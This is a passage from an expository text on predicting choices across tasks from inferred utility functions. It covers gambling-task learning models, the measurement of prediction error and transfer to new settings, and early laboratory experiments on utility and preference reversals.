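Chiu, Lin and colleagues (2008), in *Immediate gain is long-term loss*, argue that the Iowa task confounds a deck's long-term value with the frequency of its gains and losses, and they designed the Soochow task in response. A researcher who has only Iowa data might therefore conclude that a player has foresight when the player only likes frequent gains. Predicting the player's choices in the Soochow task can expose this mistake.

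Ahn and colleagues estimated each participant's parameters from one game and used them to predict the same participant's choices in the other. They compared eight models, each of which combined a utility function, a rule for learning from payoffs and a choice rule. One of them, later known as the PVL-Delta model, works as follows. A net gain of x has utility x^A, and a net loss of x has utility −w·x^A, as in prospect theory. After each card, the player moves her expectation E for that deck part of the way towards the utility u that she has just received:

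new E = old E + a·(u − old E).

The parameter a, between 0 and 1, determines how quickly new experience replaces old. Her chance of choosing a deck rises with its E, and a fourth parameter sets how consistently she follows her expectations.

The utility function can change which decks she prefers. With A = 0.5, w = 2 and money measured in hundreds of dollars, nine of every ten cards in deck B have a utility of 1. The remaining card, a net loss of 1,150 dollars, has a utility of −2 × √11.5, or about −6.8. The total for the ten cards is about 2.2, so this player on average finds the deck attractive even though it loses money. With a straight-line function and equal weight for gains and losses, the total would be −2.5.

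Ahn and colleagues evaluated the models by their fit to the choices used for estimation and by their short-term and long-term predictions in the other game. They concluded that models with the prospect-theory utility function could predict choices in the other game, but the best learning rule differed between short-term and long-term predictions. According to Steingroever and colleagues, PVL-Delta was the best of the eight models at predicting a player's entire sequence of choices.

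A rival learning rule, the decay rule, lets the expected value of a deck fade as the player chooses it less often. Yechiam and Busemeyer (2008), in *Evaluating generalizability and parameter consistency in learning models*, found that a decay rule fitted the data better but generalized poorly for individuals and gave inconsistent parameters. Worthy, Pang and Byrne (2013), in *Decomposing the roles of perseveration and expected value representation*, suggest that this is because decay rules use a single quantity for both how highly a player values a deck and her tendency to stick with it, so a habit of choosing a deck can be mistaken for a preference for it.

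Long-term prediction is a better test of an inferred utility function than short-term prediction. A forecaster who knows what the player has just chosen can use habit to predict the next card, copying past behaviour in the new task. To predict a whole sequence, the forecaster has to work from the parameters alone.

Although PVL-Delta made good long-term predictions, Steingroever and colleagues found that it could not reproduce the choices of people who prefer the bad decks. Of the 394 healthy players in their pool of Iowa data, 18 had a pronounced preference for these decks. The researchers also report that rankings of such models vary with the data set and the evaluation method.

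### What to blame for a failed prediction

A forecast of a new choice relies on a utility function, a choice rule, an assumption about the person's beliefs, and an assumption that the wording of the options doesn't matter. It also relies on estimates from a limited number of choices. If the forecast is wrong, any of these may be the cause.

Wilcox's *Predicting Risky Choices Out-of-Context* studied the effect of imprecise estimates. It used a 1994 experiment by Hey and Orme in which people chose between lotteries with prizes of 0, 10, 20 and 30 pounds. For each of 68 people, Wilcox fitted expected utility and a logistic choice rule to 100 choices between lotteries that could pay nothing. He then predicted 50 choices between lotteries with the same sets of probabilities but prizes of 10, 20 and 30 pounds. People chose the safer lottery in 72% of the fitted choices and 34% of the predicted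 ones, so a forecaster could not simply extrapolate their past behaviour. The model also predicted poorly. When it gave the safer lottery a high probability of being chosen, people chose it much less often than that.

The predictions could have been this bad even if people's attitudes to risk had not changed with the prizes. Wilcox tested this by simulating 100 experiments of the same size, in which everyone obeyed expected utility and nobody's parameters changed. He then fitted the true model to each simulated person's first 100 choices, and the predictions were about as bad as for the real people. For example, when a simulated person's true probability of choosing the safer lottery was about 0.275, a quarter of the predictions were 0.5 or more, and a tenth were above 0.75.

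The sum of squared prediction errors for the real people was 276. In the middle 80% of the simulated experiments it was between 242 and 290, and it would have averaged 171 if the predictions had used the true probabilities. Imprecise estimates could therefore explain an error this large even if preferences did not change. The real people's preferences may still have changed, though, since this much noise could hide a moderate change.

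Differences between people were even harder to predict. Wilcox reports that the true probabilities could explain 60 to 70% of the variation in how often simulated people chose the safer lottery in the new choices, while the estimated probabilities typically explained barely 10%. Each person's share of safe choices among the first 100 was a cruder predictor but did much better. For the real people, it had a correlation of 0.46 with their share in the new choices, which explains about 21% of the variation. Weak correlations between people's measured risk aversion in different tasks may therefore be partly due to short experiments.

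A researcher can separate the choice rule from the utility function by keeping one fixed and changing the other. Wilcox (2008), in *Stochastically more risk averse*, did this with the same experiment because he had found a problem with choice rules that depend on the plain difference between two options' values. For example, one option might be 100 pounds for sure and the other an even chance of 50 or 150 pounds. With the power function, the logistic rule and T = 1, someone with η = 0.5 chooses the sure sum with a probability of 66%. Someone with η = 0.9 is more risk averse, but she chooses it with a probability of only 55%, because her utility curve is so flat at these amounts that the two options have almost the same value.

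Wilcox's alternative, contextual utility, divides the difference by the range of utilities on offer:

P(S) = H( λ · [V(S) − V(R)] / [v(z_max) − v(z_min)] ).

P(S) is the probability of choosing the safer lottery S over the riskier lottery R, and z_max and z_min are the best and worst prizes in the pair. H is an S-shaped curve like σ in the logistic rule, and λ sets how precisely the person chooses. With a logistic H and λ = 10, the person with η = 0.5 still has a 66% chance of choosing the sure sum, and the person with η = 0.9 now has a 77% chance. The rule needs no extra parameter. Wilcox adapted the idea from perception research, in which listeners confuse particular tones more often when the experiment includes a wider range of tones.

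He combined four choice rules with two utility theories, expected utility and rank-dependent utility, which distorts probabilities much as cumulative prospect theory does. Since fitting each person separately had proved so unreliable, he estimated how the parameters vary across the 80 people in the experiment. When he fitted the models to all three sets of prizes, changing the utility theory made more difference than changing the choice rule. With contextual utility as the choice rule, switching to rank-dependent utility raised the log likelihood by about 107 points. Apart from one choice rule that did badly throughout, changing the rule raised it by at most about 51.

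When he fitted the models to two sets of prizes and predicted choices from the third, the order reversed, and the choice rule mattered more than the utility theory. Again excluding the rule that did badly, changing the choice rule gained up to 113 points, while changing the utility theory gained at most 21. Contextual utility gave the best predictions under both theories. A researcher using only the usual logistic rule could easily have blamed the utility function for errors that came from the choice rule. This is one experiment with four prizes, so the gains may differ in size elsewhere, but any researcher with several choice rules can make the same comparison.

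Beliefs and wording are unlikely to explain the errors in these predictions, because the lotteries had stated probabilities and came in the same form throughout. Both usually change when the researcher moves from lotteries to insurance. A household has to estimate how likely a burst pipe is, so a forecast that assumes the actual frequency may fail even if the utility function is right. The researcher can ask people for their estimates, or add a version of the new task that states the probabilities. If the forecast works only when the probabilities are stated, her assumption about beliefs was probably wrong. To check the effect of wording, she can describe the original lotteries as insurance and see whether people's choices change. If they do, the wording alone can make the forecast less accurate, even when the stakes stay the same.

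If the forecast still fails, the researcher can refit the model to the new choices. If it fits badly even with its best parameters, its form is wrong for that task. If it fits well but with different parameters, the assumption of parameter stability has failed, although a flexible model may also fit well even if its form is wrong. In *An improved cognitive model of the Iowa and Soochow Gambling Tasks*, Dai, Kerestes and colleagues (2015) explicitly sought a model that fit both card games well and gave consistent estimates across them. It also helps to change something in the experiment that ought to affect only one parameter. Steingroever and colleagues assessed such changes for PVL-Delta, and the changes worked as intended for all but one of its four parameters.

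### Decisions to make before seeing the new choices

A researcher could also use any of these explanations to excuse a bad result, so she should make four decisions before she sees the new choices.

The researcher should first specify what is new about the task. Wilcox changed only the prizes, Busemeyer and Wang mainly the size of the payoffs, and Ahn and colleagues the whole game. A failure is easier to explain when the change is small, but forecasters usually face larger changes. The test can also predict a different kind of behaviour. Busemeyer and Wang mention an application that estimated parameters from people's choices and used them to predict how long the choices took. They also allow the conditions to be divided at random between fitting and prediction, but expect a deliberate division to distinguish better between models.

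The researcher also chooses **which parameters stay fixed**. The strictest test fixes all of them. Busemeyer and Wang accept a weaker version in which the researcher estimates some new parameters from the test data, provided that every model gets the same number of them. But even one new parameter can make a test much easier to pass. For example, if she re-estimates T in the logistic rule, a larger T can improve the fit of a model that made confident, wrong predictions, because it moves all the model's predictions towards 50%. Re-estimating T may be justified if she claims that only the utility function carries over, but she should make that claim beforehand.

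How much a model's success shows depends on which rival models it beats. Two utility theories that share a bad choice rule may both predict poorly, so each theory is worth testing with several rules. At least one rival should not use an inferred utility function. For lotteries, this rival could predict from the person's earlier share of safe choices. For card games, *A Simplified Model of Choice Behavior under Uncertainty* cites research suggesting that a simple rule of staying with a deck after a gain and switching after a loss may be enough.

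Finally, she has to decide what would count as failure. The generalization criterion only ranks models, so it picks a best one even when all of them predict badly. A utility function that predicts a person's choices less accurately than their earlier share of safe choices does has failed at forecasting, whatever the reason. To conclude that the model is wrong, the researcher also needs to know how large an error to expect if it is right. She can find out by simulating people who obey the model, as Wilcox did, and she should do so before collecting data. If the simulated people are often as hard to predict as she expects real people to be, she needs more choices per person or a different design.

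She should also choose the measure of error in advance. It could be squared error, log likelihood or an average over several settings, such as the transfer error. The choice matters because log likelihood penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than squared error does. For practical forecasts, she can base the limit on error on the decision at hand. In the earlier insurance example, expected utility predicted that 54% of households would buy the policy with a deductible at a price of $1,300, and the model with distorted probabilities predicted 42%. Suppose the regulator decides beforehand to reject any model that misses by more than five percentage points. If 36% of households then buy the policy, the regulator should reject both models, because expected utility misses by 18 points and the model with distorted probabilities, though closer, misses by six.

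## Scoring predictions in a new setting

The generalization criterion ranks models by their errors on one new design. A forecaster usually also needs to know how large the errors will be in a setting nobody has studied, and whether it is worth collecting data there first. Andrews and colleagues define scores for both purposes and give a way to estimate the range in which a score will fall.

### Three measures of transfer

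Suppose a researcher has a sample of answers from setting A and wants to make predictions in setting B. She fits a method to sample A and obtains a prediction rule f_A, which turns the description x of a choice problem into a predicted answer. The error of a rule f on a sample S is its average loss,

e(f, S) = (1/m) · Σ ℓ(f(x), y).

Here m is the number of answers in S, y is an actual answer, and ℓ is a measure of the gap between prediction and answer, such as the squared difference. If she later obtains a sample from B, she can refit the same method to it and get another rule, f_B. The three measures are

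transfer error = e(f_A, B),

normalized transfer error = e(f_A, B) / minₖ e(f_B^k, B),

transfer deterioration = e(f_A, B) / e(f_B, B),

where k runs over a list of methods that the researcher has chosen in advance.

Transfer error measures how far off her predictions will be. A large value may mean that the method is poor, or that the people in B are hard for any method to predict. Normalized transfer error helps distinguish the two by dividing the transferred rule's error by the lowest error that any listed method achieves when fitted to B itself. A value of 2 means that the transferred rule's error is twice that lowest error. The March 2025 version of the paper renames this measure "transfer shortfall". Transfer deterioration compares the transferred rule with the same method fitted to B, so it shows how much she would gain by collecting data in B and refitting.

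In a single new setting, the first two measures always rank methods in the same order, because every method's error is divided by the same number. Their averages over several settings can rank the methods differently. The invented figures below are for three methods in one setting where people are easy to predict and another where they are hard to predict. The error after refitting is in brackets.

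| Method | Error, easy setting | Error, hard setting | Mean transfer error | Mean normalized error | Mean deterioration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 3 (1) | 11 (10) | 7 | 2.05 | 2.05 |
| Q | 1.5 (1.2) | 13 (10.4) | 7.25 | 1.4 | 1.25 |
| R | 14 (14) | 14 (14) | 14 | 7.7 | 1 |

A different method does best on each measure. P has the lowest average error, but it predicts badly in the easy setting, where a good prediction was possible, which worsens its normalized score. R has a perfect deterioration score because refitting does not improve its predictions. A rule with no parameters always scores 1, however bad its predictions are, so low deterioration is no reason to use a method.

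The two ratios also put transferred rules at a slight disadvantage, because the rule in the numerator was fitted without any data from B, while the rules in the denominator were fitted to that data. Andrews and colleagues acknowledge this in their 2023 draft. Flexible methods are penalized most on deterioration, because they match any sample they are fitted to very closely.

### Completeness and restrictiveness

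Completeness measures how much of the possible improvement over a naive rule a model achieves. Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, gives the formula as

completeness = (E_naive − E_model) / (E_naive − E_best).

For lotteries, the naive rule might predict that everyone values each one at its average payout. E_best is the lowest error any rule could achieve with the same information. If many people have priced each lottery, a researcher can estimate E_best from the error of a lookup table that predicts the average answer for each lottery.

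*Measuring the Completeness of Theories* uses 8,906 certainty equivalents from 179 students in Zurich, who all priced the same 50 lotteries. Students gave different answers to the same lottery, so even the best rule based only on the prizes and probabilities makes errors. Suppose the naive rule has an average squared error of 100, the lookup table 80 and a model 82. The model's completeness is 18/20, or 90%, although it removes only 18% of the naive rule's error. A completeness of 90% means that another formula using the same information could improve little on the model. To predict individuals better, the researcher would need more information about them or about how the experimenters presented the lotteries.

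According to Liang, economic models are nearly complete for lotteries with two or three prizes and known probabilities, but machine-learning methods predict much better than they do when people don't know the probabilities. We therefore can't infer a model's completeness in one task from its completeness in another.

A high score may also come from flexibility, as with the 95% that cumulative prospect theory achieves on average answers. Restrictiveness measures how much a model rules out. Fudenberg and colleagues define it as

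restrictiveness = E[d(M, f)] / E[d(base, f)].

Here f is one of the artificial patterns of answers, and E is the average over many of them. The distance d(M, f) is the gap between f and the closest pattern that model M can produce with any parameters, and d(base, f) is the same gap for a simple baseline. A score of 0 means that the model can reproduce every pattern, and a score of 1 means that it comes no closer than the baseline.

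For example, the power function has a restrictiveness of 0 on a single coin toss for 10 dollars or nothing, because it can reproduce any answer between those amounts with some value of η. If the researcher adds a second coin toss for 10 or 5 dollars, people could give any answer between 5 and 10, but the η from the first answer allows only one. The function can't reproduce most pairs of answers, so its restrictiveness rises above 0.

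Liang reports a restrictiveness of only 0.28 for a popular version of prospect theory on two-prize lotteries. The theory rules out more when lotteries have more prizes, so a good fit to those lotteries would be better evidence for it.

The score depends on how the researcher defines the gap. In a second application, Fudenberg and colleagues simulated demand for competing products and fitted three standard models of consumer choice. The two more elaborate models matched the simulated market shares better than the simplest one, but their estimates of price elasticity (how sales respond to prices) were no more accurate. Someone forecasting the effect of a price change could therefore choose an elaborate model for its better fit to market shares without getting a more accurate forecast.

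Completeness is usually calculated for a model whose parameters come from the same kind of data as the test. In *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories*, Einsiedler (2026) takes the parameters from earlier research, drawing them at random from a distribution based on a meta-analysis of published estimates. She then predicts the answers to the Zurich study's lotteries over gains and averages the errors over the draws. Expected utility keeps 85% of the completeness it has when fitted to the data, cumulative prospect theory keeps 66%, and disappointment aversion, a theory in which disappointing prizes count for more, keeps 3%.

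These percentages are shares of each theory's own fitted score. With parameters from the literature, cumulative prospect theory had the highest completeness of the three, even though expected utility kept 85% of its fitted score. The averaging also lowers a theory's score when its estimates are scattered, because many of the draws are far from the best value. The 3% for disappointment aversion could mean that earlier estimates were wrong for these students or too scattered to be useful.

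### A range for the next setting

The transfer error from one pair of settings may be unusually low or high. Andrews and colleagues use the following procedure to estimate the error to expect in a new setting.

1. Collect samples from as many settings as possible. Call the number of settings n.
2. Choose r of them for fitting, where r is the number that a researcher would use in practice. Fit the method to these and record its error in one of the others.
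3. Repeat this for every possible choice of fitting and test settings. With n = 44 and r = 1, this produces 44 × 43 = 1,892 errors.
4. Pool the errors and choose a quantile τ. For τ = 0.95, the forecast interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

The interval covers the error in the next setting with a guaranteed probability, which is somewhat less than 90% because the next setting is not among the 44. If the analyst had its data as well, she would have 45 × 44 = 1,980 errors. When nothing distinguishes the new setting from the others in advance, the error she wants to forecast is equally likely to be any of these. She has 1,892 of them, a share of 43/45, and at least 95% of those are no higher than her upper limit. Even if all 88 missing errors were above the limit, it would still cover 0.95 × 43/45 of the total, or about 90.8%. The chance of exceeding the upper limit is therefore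 at most 9.2%, and the same reasoning applies to the lower limit. Allowing for both gives the formula in the 2023 draft:

2τ(n − r)/(n + 1) − 1 = 2 × 0.95 × 43/45 − 1 ≈ 0.816.

The guarantee is thus just over 81%. This is too pessimistic, because the calculation counts all 88 missing errors twice, once as above the upper limit and once as below the lower one. The 2025 version counts them once and gives (2τ − 1)(n − r)/(n + 1) = 0.9 × 43/45, or 86%, for the same interval.

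Adding more settings raises the guarantee towards 90%, but it doesn't necessarily narrow the interval, because the settings really differ. Adding more people to each setting makes the fitted parameters more precise, which changes the errors themselves.

### When the new setting is known to differ

The guarantee requires settings to be exchangeable. They may differ greatly, but the analyst must have no advance reason to expect the new one to differ in a particular way. A trend over time would violate this, and so would selection, such as experimenters choosing places where they expect a programme to work. Andrews and colleagues cite a set of energy-conservation experiments in which site choice was related to the size of the effect.

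Exchangeability also depends on what the analyst counts as a setting. If she has several studies, each with many groups of people, and treats each group as a setting, the interval applies to another group from the same mixture of old and new studies. To forecast the results of a new study, she should treat each study as a setting.

If she knows how the new setting differs, she can weight the errors accordingly. Let μ be the distribution of settings from which the old samples came, and ν the distribution from which the new one comes. The weight of a sample S is proportional to the likelihood ratio

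ω(S) = ν(S)/μ(S).

If samples like S are twice as common under ν as under μ, errors in predicting S count double before she takes the percentiles.

The forecaster will rarely know ω exactly, but she may be able to bound it between 1/Γ and Γ. She then uses the most extreme interval limits that any weights in that range could produce. The guarantee becomes (2τ − 1)(n − r)/(n + Γ²), which for the 44 settings is 81% if Γ = 2, 56% if Γ = 5 and 27% if Γ = 10. If she knows little about how the new setting differs, she therefore gets a wider interval and a much weaker guarantee.

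Weighting can only reuse errors that the analyst has observed. If all her samples come from people pricing lotteries, she cannot use weights to estimate how large the errors will be when people choose insurance. Policy changes raise a similar problem, because choices before and after a change are not exchangeable. Andrews and colleagues show that the method still works if each setting is a pair of samples, one from before a change and one from after, but an analyst would need many such pairs, and they are hard to obtain.

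### Forty-four groups of subjects

Andrews and colleagues applied these measures to certainty equivalents for two-prize lotteries from 44 subject pools. The data came from 14 papers, one of which supplied 30 pools, each from a different country. Each pool contained between 72 and 8,906 answers. The researchers converted all prizes to dollars. They compared several versions of cumulative prospect theory, expected utility using the power function, and two general-purpose machine-learning methods, random forests and kernel regression. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, each of which sorts lotteries into groups by yes-or-no questions and predicts one amount for each group. Kernel regression predicts the answer to a lottery mainly from the answers to similar lotteries.

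Within a pool, the machine-learning methods did slightly better. In tenfold cross-validation, each of them had a lower error than both economic theories in 38 of the 44 pools. On average, the four-parameter version of prospect theory had 1.06 times the error of the random forest, and expected utility had 1.21 times.

The ranking of the methods changed when the researchers fitted each method to one pool and used it to predict another. The table gives 86% forecast intervals for transfer error, measured as root-mean-square error in dollars and rounded to one decimal place.

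| Method | Transfer error | Normalized transfer error | Transfer deterioration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 2.6–16.4 | 1.04–2.14 | 1.00–1.30 |
| Prospect theory, four parameters | 2.5–16.0 | 1.02–2.62 | 1.00–1.82 |
| Random forest | 2.7–31.4 | 1.02–6.42 | 1.02–6.42 |
| Kernel regression | 2.8–33.6 | 1.02–5.33 | 1.01–5.29 |

The lower limits for transfer error are almost the same for all four methods, but the upper limits are about twice as high for machine learning. The economic models therefore do better mainly by avoiding very bad predictions. The random forest predicted better than prospect theory in about 35% of the pairs of pools, though rarely by much. In the worst pair for the forest, its error was almost 33 times as large as prospect theory's.

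The comparison between the two economic theories depends on the measure. The upper limit for transfer error is lower for prospect theory, but the upper limit for normalized error is lower for expected utility. Transfer errors in dollars depend heavily on how predictable a pool is and how large its prizes are. Over all pairs of pools, expected utility's largest transfer error was $22,788, but its normalized error never exceeded 4.44. So in the pool with that largest error, even the best method fitted to the pool's own answers must have had an error of more than $5,000.

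The random forest has the same interval for normalized error as for deterioration, which suggests that it was usually the best-fitting method once refitted. Its poor scores on both measures may therefore partly reflect how closely it fits its training data. That close fit cannot explain its transfer errors, which involve no refitting.

Machine learning still transferred worse when the researchers treated each of the 14 papers as one setting. It also transferred worse when they fitted the methods to three pools at a time, although the gap was smaller. They then dropped the assumption of exchangeability and compared prospect theory with the random forest for every possible Γ. Prospect theory's worst-case upper limit was no higher than the forest's at any quantile from the median up. A stricter comparison gave both methods the same weights. Even when those weights favoured the forest as much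 as possible, prospect theory had the lower limit for transfer error from roughly the 95th percentile up.

Researchers commonly choose settings for machine-learning methods, such as the depth of the trees, by cross-validation, which tests how well each setting predicts answers left out of the fitting. Andrews and colleagues found that settings chosen this way within the fitting pool predicted worse in other pools than the software's default values did.

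### New people and new lotteries

The flexible methods' poor transfer does not seem to come mainly from learning the quirks of one group of people. Andrews and colleagues tested this explanation using only the 30 pools from the single paper. People in 29 of the pools had priced the same 28 lotteries, and people in the other had priced 24 of these, so each test involved new people but no new kinds of lottery. The forecast intervals for transfer error were now indistinguishable across methods, and normalized errors stayed below about 1.3 for all of them. If quirks had been the main problem, the flexible methods should have done badly here too.

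The researchers then divided the same data by lottery. They treated each of the 24 lotteries that all the pools had in common as a setting and combined everyone's answers to it. They trained each method on one lottery and tested its predictions on another. The economic models did much better than machine learning, by an even larger margin than in the main analysis. Learning from a single lottery is an extreme test for a general-purpose method, but the economic models also did better when all the methods learned from three or five lotteries.

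A small example from the paper shows why. Suppose the only data are that someone values a coin toss for 10 dollars or nothing at 3 dollars. Expected utility fits this with η = 0.42, and a decision tree fits it by predicting 3 for every lottery. If the next person values the same toss at 4 dollars, both are wrong by 1. Now suppose the new lottery is a 10% chance of 20 dollars and otherwise 10, and the observed answer is 11. With 1 − η ≈ 0.576, expected utility predicts

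(0.1 × 20^0.576 + 0.9 × 10^0.576)^(1/0.576) ≈ 10.9.

Its squared error is about 0.02. The tree still predicts 3, less than the smallest prize, and its squared error is 64. (Both versions of the paper print η ≈ 0.64, but with that value the coin toss would be worth only 1.46 dollars, so it does not fit the first answer.)

The example is good evidence against the tree but weak evidence about the inferred utility function. With any η from 0 to 1, the formula predicts between 10.72 and 11 dollars for the new lottery, because its prediction always lies between the two prizes and the smaller prize is much more likely here. With η = 0, it predicts the average payout, which is exactly 11 dollars. Expected utility succeeds here because of its form, and the η learned from the coin toss makes the prediction slightly worse.

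None of the study's eight methods simply predicts the average payout, so the results as a whole do not show how much the fitted parameters contributed. Expected utility's low deterioration could mean that η is similar across pools, or that predictions for these lotteries hardly depend on η. An analyst can check whether the fitted model improves on the average payout by using that payout as the naive rule in the completeness formula and replacing E_model with the transfer error. A negative score means that the average payout predicted better than the fitted model.

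The type of lottery also helped to predict how large the economic models' advantage would be. Andrews and colleagues predicted the ratio of the random forest's error to prospect theory's from features of the lotteries and the sample sizes, without using anyone's answers. Their predictions had a mean squared error of 0.76, compared with 2.57 for the best constant guess. The most useful single feature was whether the larger prize varied among the lotteries used for fitting. The predicted ratio was 5.47 for methods fitted to the three pools in which it did not vary, and 1.43 for methods fitted to the others.

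Before collecting any new answers, a forecaster can therefore check whether the old tasks cover the range of the new ones. If they do, a flexible method may transfer as well as an economic model; otherwise, she has to rely on a formula to extrapolate. Liang mentions a study of cash-transfer programmes in which economic models also gave better recommendations for new places than machine learning did, but thinks more evidence is needed to show how general the pattern is.

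### How small an error is small enough

A score alone cannot show whether a model is good enough to use, because that depends on the consequences of its errors. A planner who needs only the average answer of a large group can tolerate large errors about individuals if those errors cancel out, but someone who makes each person a separate offer cannot.

Errors of the same size can also have different costs. Suppose a company has issued tickets for the coin toss and expects to pay out 5 dollars on each. It wants to buy them back at the price a model predicts holders will accept, and each holder would accept 3 dollars. If the model predicts 2.90 dollars, the holders refuse and the company loses an expected saving of 2 dollars per ticket. If it predicts 3.10 dollars, the company overpays by 10 cents per ticket. Both predictions are off by 10 cents, so they have the same squared error.

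A less accurate model can be more profitable. Suppose a company must pay 5.00 per ticket unless the holder accepts a lower offer, and holders accept any offer above 3.00. If the company offers what a model predicts, and the model always predicts 3.50, the squared error is 0.25 and the company saves 1.50 per ticket. Another model predicts 2.90 half the time and 3.10 the other half. Its squared error is only 0.01, but half the holders refuse, so the company saves an average of 95 cents. The company could save about 1.90 with the second model by adding slightly more than 10 cents to every offer, but it needs to know how much refusals cost to see that it should do this.

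Andrews and colleagues prove that the guarantee for their forecast interval holds for any score an analyst can compute from the fitting and test samples, so the company could use the money lost per ticket instead of squared error. It would then have a range for its losses with the next group of ticket holders and could compare the upper limit with what it can afford.

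## Laboratory experiments with the same people on different tasks

The 44 subject pools contained different people who did the same task. To find out whether an inferred utility function describes a particular person, researchers have to give that person different tasks.

### Dice bets at Harvard

Mosteller and Nogee published the first such test in *An Experimental Measurement of Utility* (1951). Frederick Mosteller was a statistician who had worked with Friedman and Savage during the war and discussed the design with them by letter. Philip Nogee was a graduate student in psychology. In Moscati's account, ten Harvard undergraduates and five Massachusetts National Guardsmen played a dice game from February to May 1949, and each received a dollar at the start of every session. The experimenters showed a hand of five dice, scored as in poker, and a sum of money. A player could refuse the bet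 or roll five dice to try to beat the hand. If he beat it, he won the sum, which ranged from 2.5 cents to $5.07. Otherwise he lost 5 cents. The experimenters told him the odds.

People rarely announce that they are indifferent, so Mosteller and Nogee counted a player as indifferent to a bet if he accepted it half the time. They set the utility of winning nothing at 0 and that of losing 5 cents at −1. If a player has a chance p of winning a sum M and is indifferent, then

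p · u(M) − (1 − p) = 0, hence u(M) = (1 − p)/p.

For a hand that he beats one time in six, u(M) is 5. If he accepts this bet half the time when it pays 25 cents, his utility at that point is proportional to money, since 25 cents is five times the 5 cents he risks. If the bet must pay 40 cents before he accepts it half the time, he is risk averse. Mosteller and Nogee found one such point for each of seven hands and joined the points with straight lines. The students' curves tended to be concave and the guardsmen's convex. One student chose so erratically that they could not draw a curve for him.

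They then used the curves to predict choices about "doublet" bets, in which a player faced two hands at once. He won one sum for beating only the weaker hand and another for beating both, and lost 5 cents if he beat neither. If a player is indifferent between betting and passing when an even chance pays 8 cents, and when a one-in-three chance pays 25 cents, his utilities for these sums are 1 and 2. Suppose he is then offered a doublet with a 30% chance of winning 8 cents, a 10% chance of winning 25 cents and a 60% chance of losing 5. Its expected utility is 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 − 0.6 = −0.1, so he should refuse, although the bet would earn him 1.9 cents on average. Someone who assumed he cares only about average winnings would predict that he accepts.

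Mosteller and Nogee judged that their predictions "are not so good as might be hoped, but their general direction is correct". Davidson, Siegel and Suppes (1955), in *Some Experiments and Related Theory on the Measurement of Utility*, complained that Mosteller and Nogee did not specify precisely what they had predicted, which made the success of the predictions difficult to assess. Mosteller and Nogee did compare their fitted curves with one rival, expected money value, and the curves predicted slightly better when players chose between two uncertain bets. No player always took the option with the higher expected money value, even though each had a card in front of him showing whether a bet was better or worse than fair.

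Davidson and colleagues also pointed out that almost every choice in the experiment was between gambling and not gambling. Suppose a player enjoys rolling the dice, and the enjoyment is worth 0.1 on his utility scale. If his chance of winning is one in six, the sum that makes him indifferent has a utility of 4.4, but the formula assigns it 5. The doublets offered the same enjoyment, so a utility curve with this error might predict his choices on them fairly well and still fail when he has to choose between two gambles.

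A third difficulty, which Mosteller and Nogee recognized, is that distorted probabilities could explain the same choices as curved utilities. A 1955 experiment by the psychologist Ward Edwards suggests that this mattered. Friedman and Sunder report that he estimated both utilities and distorted probabilities for five male undergraduates and used them to predict later choices between pairs of bets. The predictions were far better than a coin flip, but mainly because of the probabilities, and the students' utility curves were nearly straight.

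In their own experiment, with 19 male students at Stanford, Davidson and colleagues mostly used choices between two gambles, so that any pleasure in gambling cancelled out. They also wanted to check the spacing of the utilities, which Mosteller and Nogee had assumed. They set the utility of losing 4 cents at −1 and that of winning 6 cents at 1, then looked for sums with utilities of −5, −3, 3 and 5. If the spacing is right, a subject should value an even chance of the sums at 5 and −3 the same as an even chance of the sums at 3 and −1, because both pairs of utilities add up to 2. A clear preference for either gamble would show that the scale is wrong for that subject. Davidson and colleagues concluded that utility can be measured for some people under appropriate circumstances.

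The method worked less well with non-monetary prizes. In *Experimental Measurement of Utility by Use of a Linear Programming Model*, Davidson and Suppes (1956) tried to measure utilities for such prizes and use them to predict further choices. According to Moscati, their subjects were seven music students who chose between gambles for classical music records. So many of the students' choices were circular, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A, that the results meant little.

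Friedman and Savage thought Mosteller and Nogee's results justified "mild optimism" about expected utility. Their critics replied that the results were inconclusive and would hardly extend to realistic situations. Both readings were reasonable, since the new bets were more complicated versions of the old ones and people still answered yes or no. Twenty years later, two psychologists asked people for a different kind of answer.

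### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, asked people to choose between bets such as these:

- a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1
- a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2.

The average payouts are almost equal, $3.95 and $3.94. Later the subjects saw each bet alone and priced it. In some experiments they gave the lowest price at which they would sell the bet, and in another they gave the highest price they would pay for it.

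Under expected utility, a person choosing between two bets must choose the one she prices higher, because her price for a bet is the amount of money she values as much as the bet, and she prefers more money to less. This holds whatever the shape of her utility curve, and even if she distorts the probabilities, as long as the curve and the distortion are the same when she prices bets and when she chooses between them.

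The table gives the shares of all responses in three experiments. "Safer" means the bet with the better chance of winning, and "long shot" means the one with the larger prize.

| Experiment | Chose safer, priced safer higher | Chose safer, priced long shot higher | Chose long shot, priced safer higher | Chose long shot, priced long shot higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 173 students, selling prices, imaginary bets | 8.5% | 42.5% | 3.1% | 45.9% |
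| 66 students, buying prices, imaginary bets | 26.1% | 27.1% | 12.7% | 34.1% |
| 14 students, selling prices, real bets | 25.0% | 32.1% | 4.8% | 38.1% |

In the first experiment, when students had chosen the safer bet, they put a higher price on the long shot 83% of the time. When they had chosen the long shot, they put a higher price on the safer bet only 6% of the time. These rates were 51% and 27% in the second experiment, and 56% and 11% in the third.

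These shares also show how badly the prices would have served a forecaster. Suppose she had a utility function that reproduced every student's prices perfectly and used it to predict the choices. She would have been right whenever the choice and the prices agreed, which is 54% of the time in the first experiment, 60% in the second and 63% in the third. Had she ignored the prices and predicted the safer bet every time, she would have been right 51%, 53% and 57% of the time. (Lichtenstein and Slovic picked pairs with similar average payouts in order to produce reversals. For bets of very different value, prices would surely predict choices much better.)

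Ratings from the first experiment suggest that the students cared which bet they got, even when their choices and prices conflicted. They rated the strength of each preference from 1 to 4. The average rating was 3.10 when they chose the safer bet but later priced the long shot higher, and 3.06 when their answers were consistent.

Careless mistakes are another possibility. Lichtenstein and Slovic considered a null model in which every student has a single preference between the two bets, but sometimes reports the wrong one. Let p be the share of cases in which the safer bet is truly preferred, r the rate of error in choosing and s the rate of error in pricing. Call the four shares in a row of the table a, b, c and d, from left to right. If the errors are independent,

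(a + d) − (b + c) = (1 − 2r)(1 − 2s)

ad − bc = p(1 − p)(1 − 2r)(1 − 2s).

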